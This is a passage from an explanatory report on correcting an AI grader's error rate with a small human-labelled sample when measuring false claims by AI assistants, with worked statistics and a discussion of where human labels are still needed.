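corrected rate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate − people's rate on the small sample)

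Suppose the grader marks 10.4% of 10,000 claims false. On another 500 claims, chosen at random from the same source, it marks 10.0% false and people mark 8.2% false. The grader's rate is 1.8 points too high, so the corrected rate is 8.6%.

The standard error is

√[p(1 − p) ÷ n + v ÷ m]

where p is the grader's rate, n is the size of the large sample and m is the size of the small one. v measures how much the grader's errors vary. It equals the share of claims the grader gets wrong minus the square of its average error, here 0.018.

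| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | ±2.4 points |
| With a grader that is wrong on 3% of claims | ±1.6 points |
| With a grader that is wrong on 8% of claims | ±2.5 points |

With the better grader, 500 human labels are as informative as about 1,100 without it. The worse grader is right 92% of the time but adds nothing, because it makes about as many mistakes as there are false claims. When false claims are rare, a grader has to be extremely accurate to save much human work.

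*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes an improved version called PPI++, which gives the grader's labels less weight when they help less. Researchers can also try to identify the most useful labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choices in 68% of chatbot comparisons, and the researchers trained a second model to predict in which comparisons it would match.

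These methods correct the grader towards the human labels, even when those labels are wrong. If the charity's raters miss 30% of false claims, the corrected rate will leave those claims out too. The charity also needs a random human-labelled sample from each assistant, because a correction based on assistant A's claims could be wrong for assistant B's.

### The human labels that are still needed

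The 2026 studies all rely on people to decide what counts as a good answer. In ClinConsensus, physicians wrote the criteria, and physicians' answers set the threshold for credit. One group answered 285 cases, and another found that the answers met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave AI models credit only for answers that met at least 10. Because GPT-5.1 grades strictly, the threshold would probably have been lower if it had scored the physicians' answers instead.

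People also have to settle claims that experts disagree on. NewsBench's grader did worst where the experts agreed least, so senior fact-checkers decided the labels used to test the grader.

A grader that worked last year also needs checking on new material. Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of NewsBench's questions each month to keep up with events. The charity should collect new human labels whenever it changes the grader, an assistant is updated, or people start asking about a new kind of medicine. About 100 claims may be enough for a replacement test, but the charity would need far more to measure how often the grader misses rare, dangerous errors.

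Questions about offence or harm need labels from the people affected. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that reflected only the views of the larger of two groups usually passed the test. They suggest running the test separately within each group. To use a grader on words such as "addicts", the charity would need at least three people who take methadone to label each answer.
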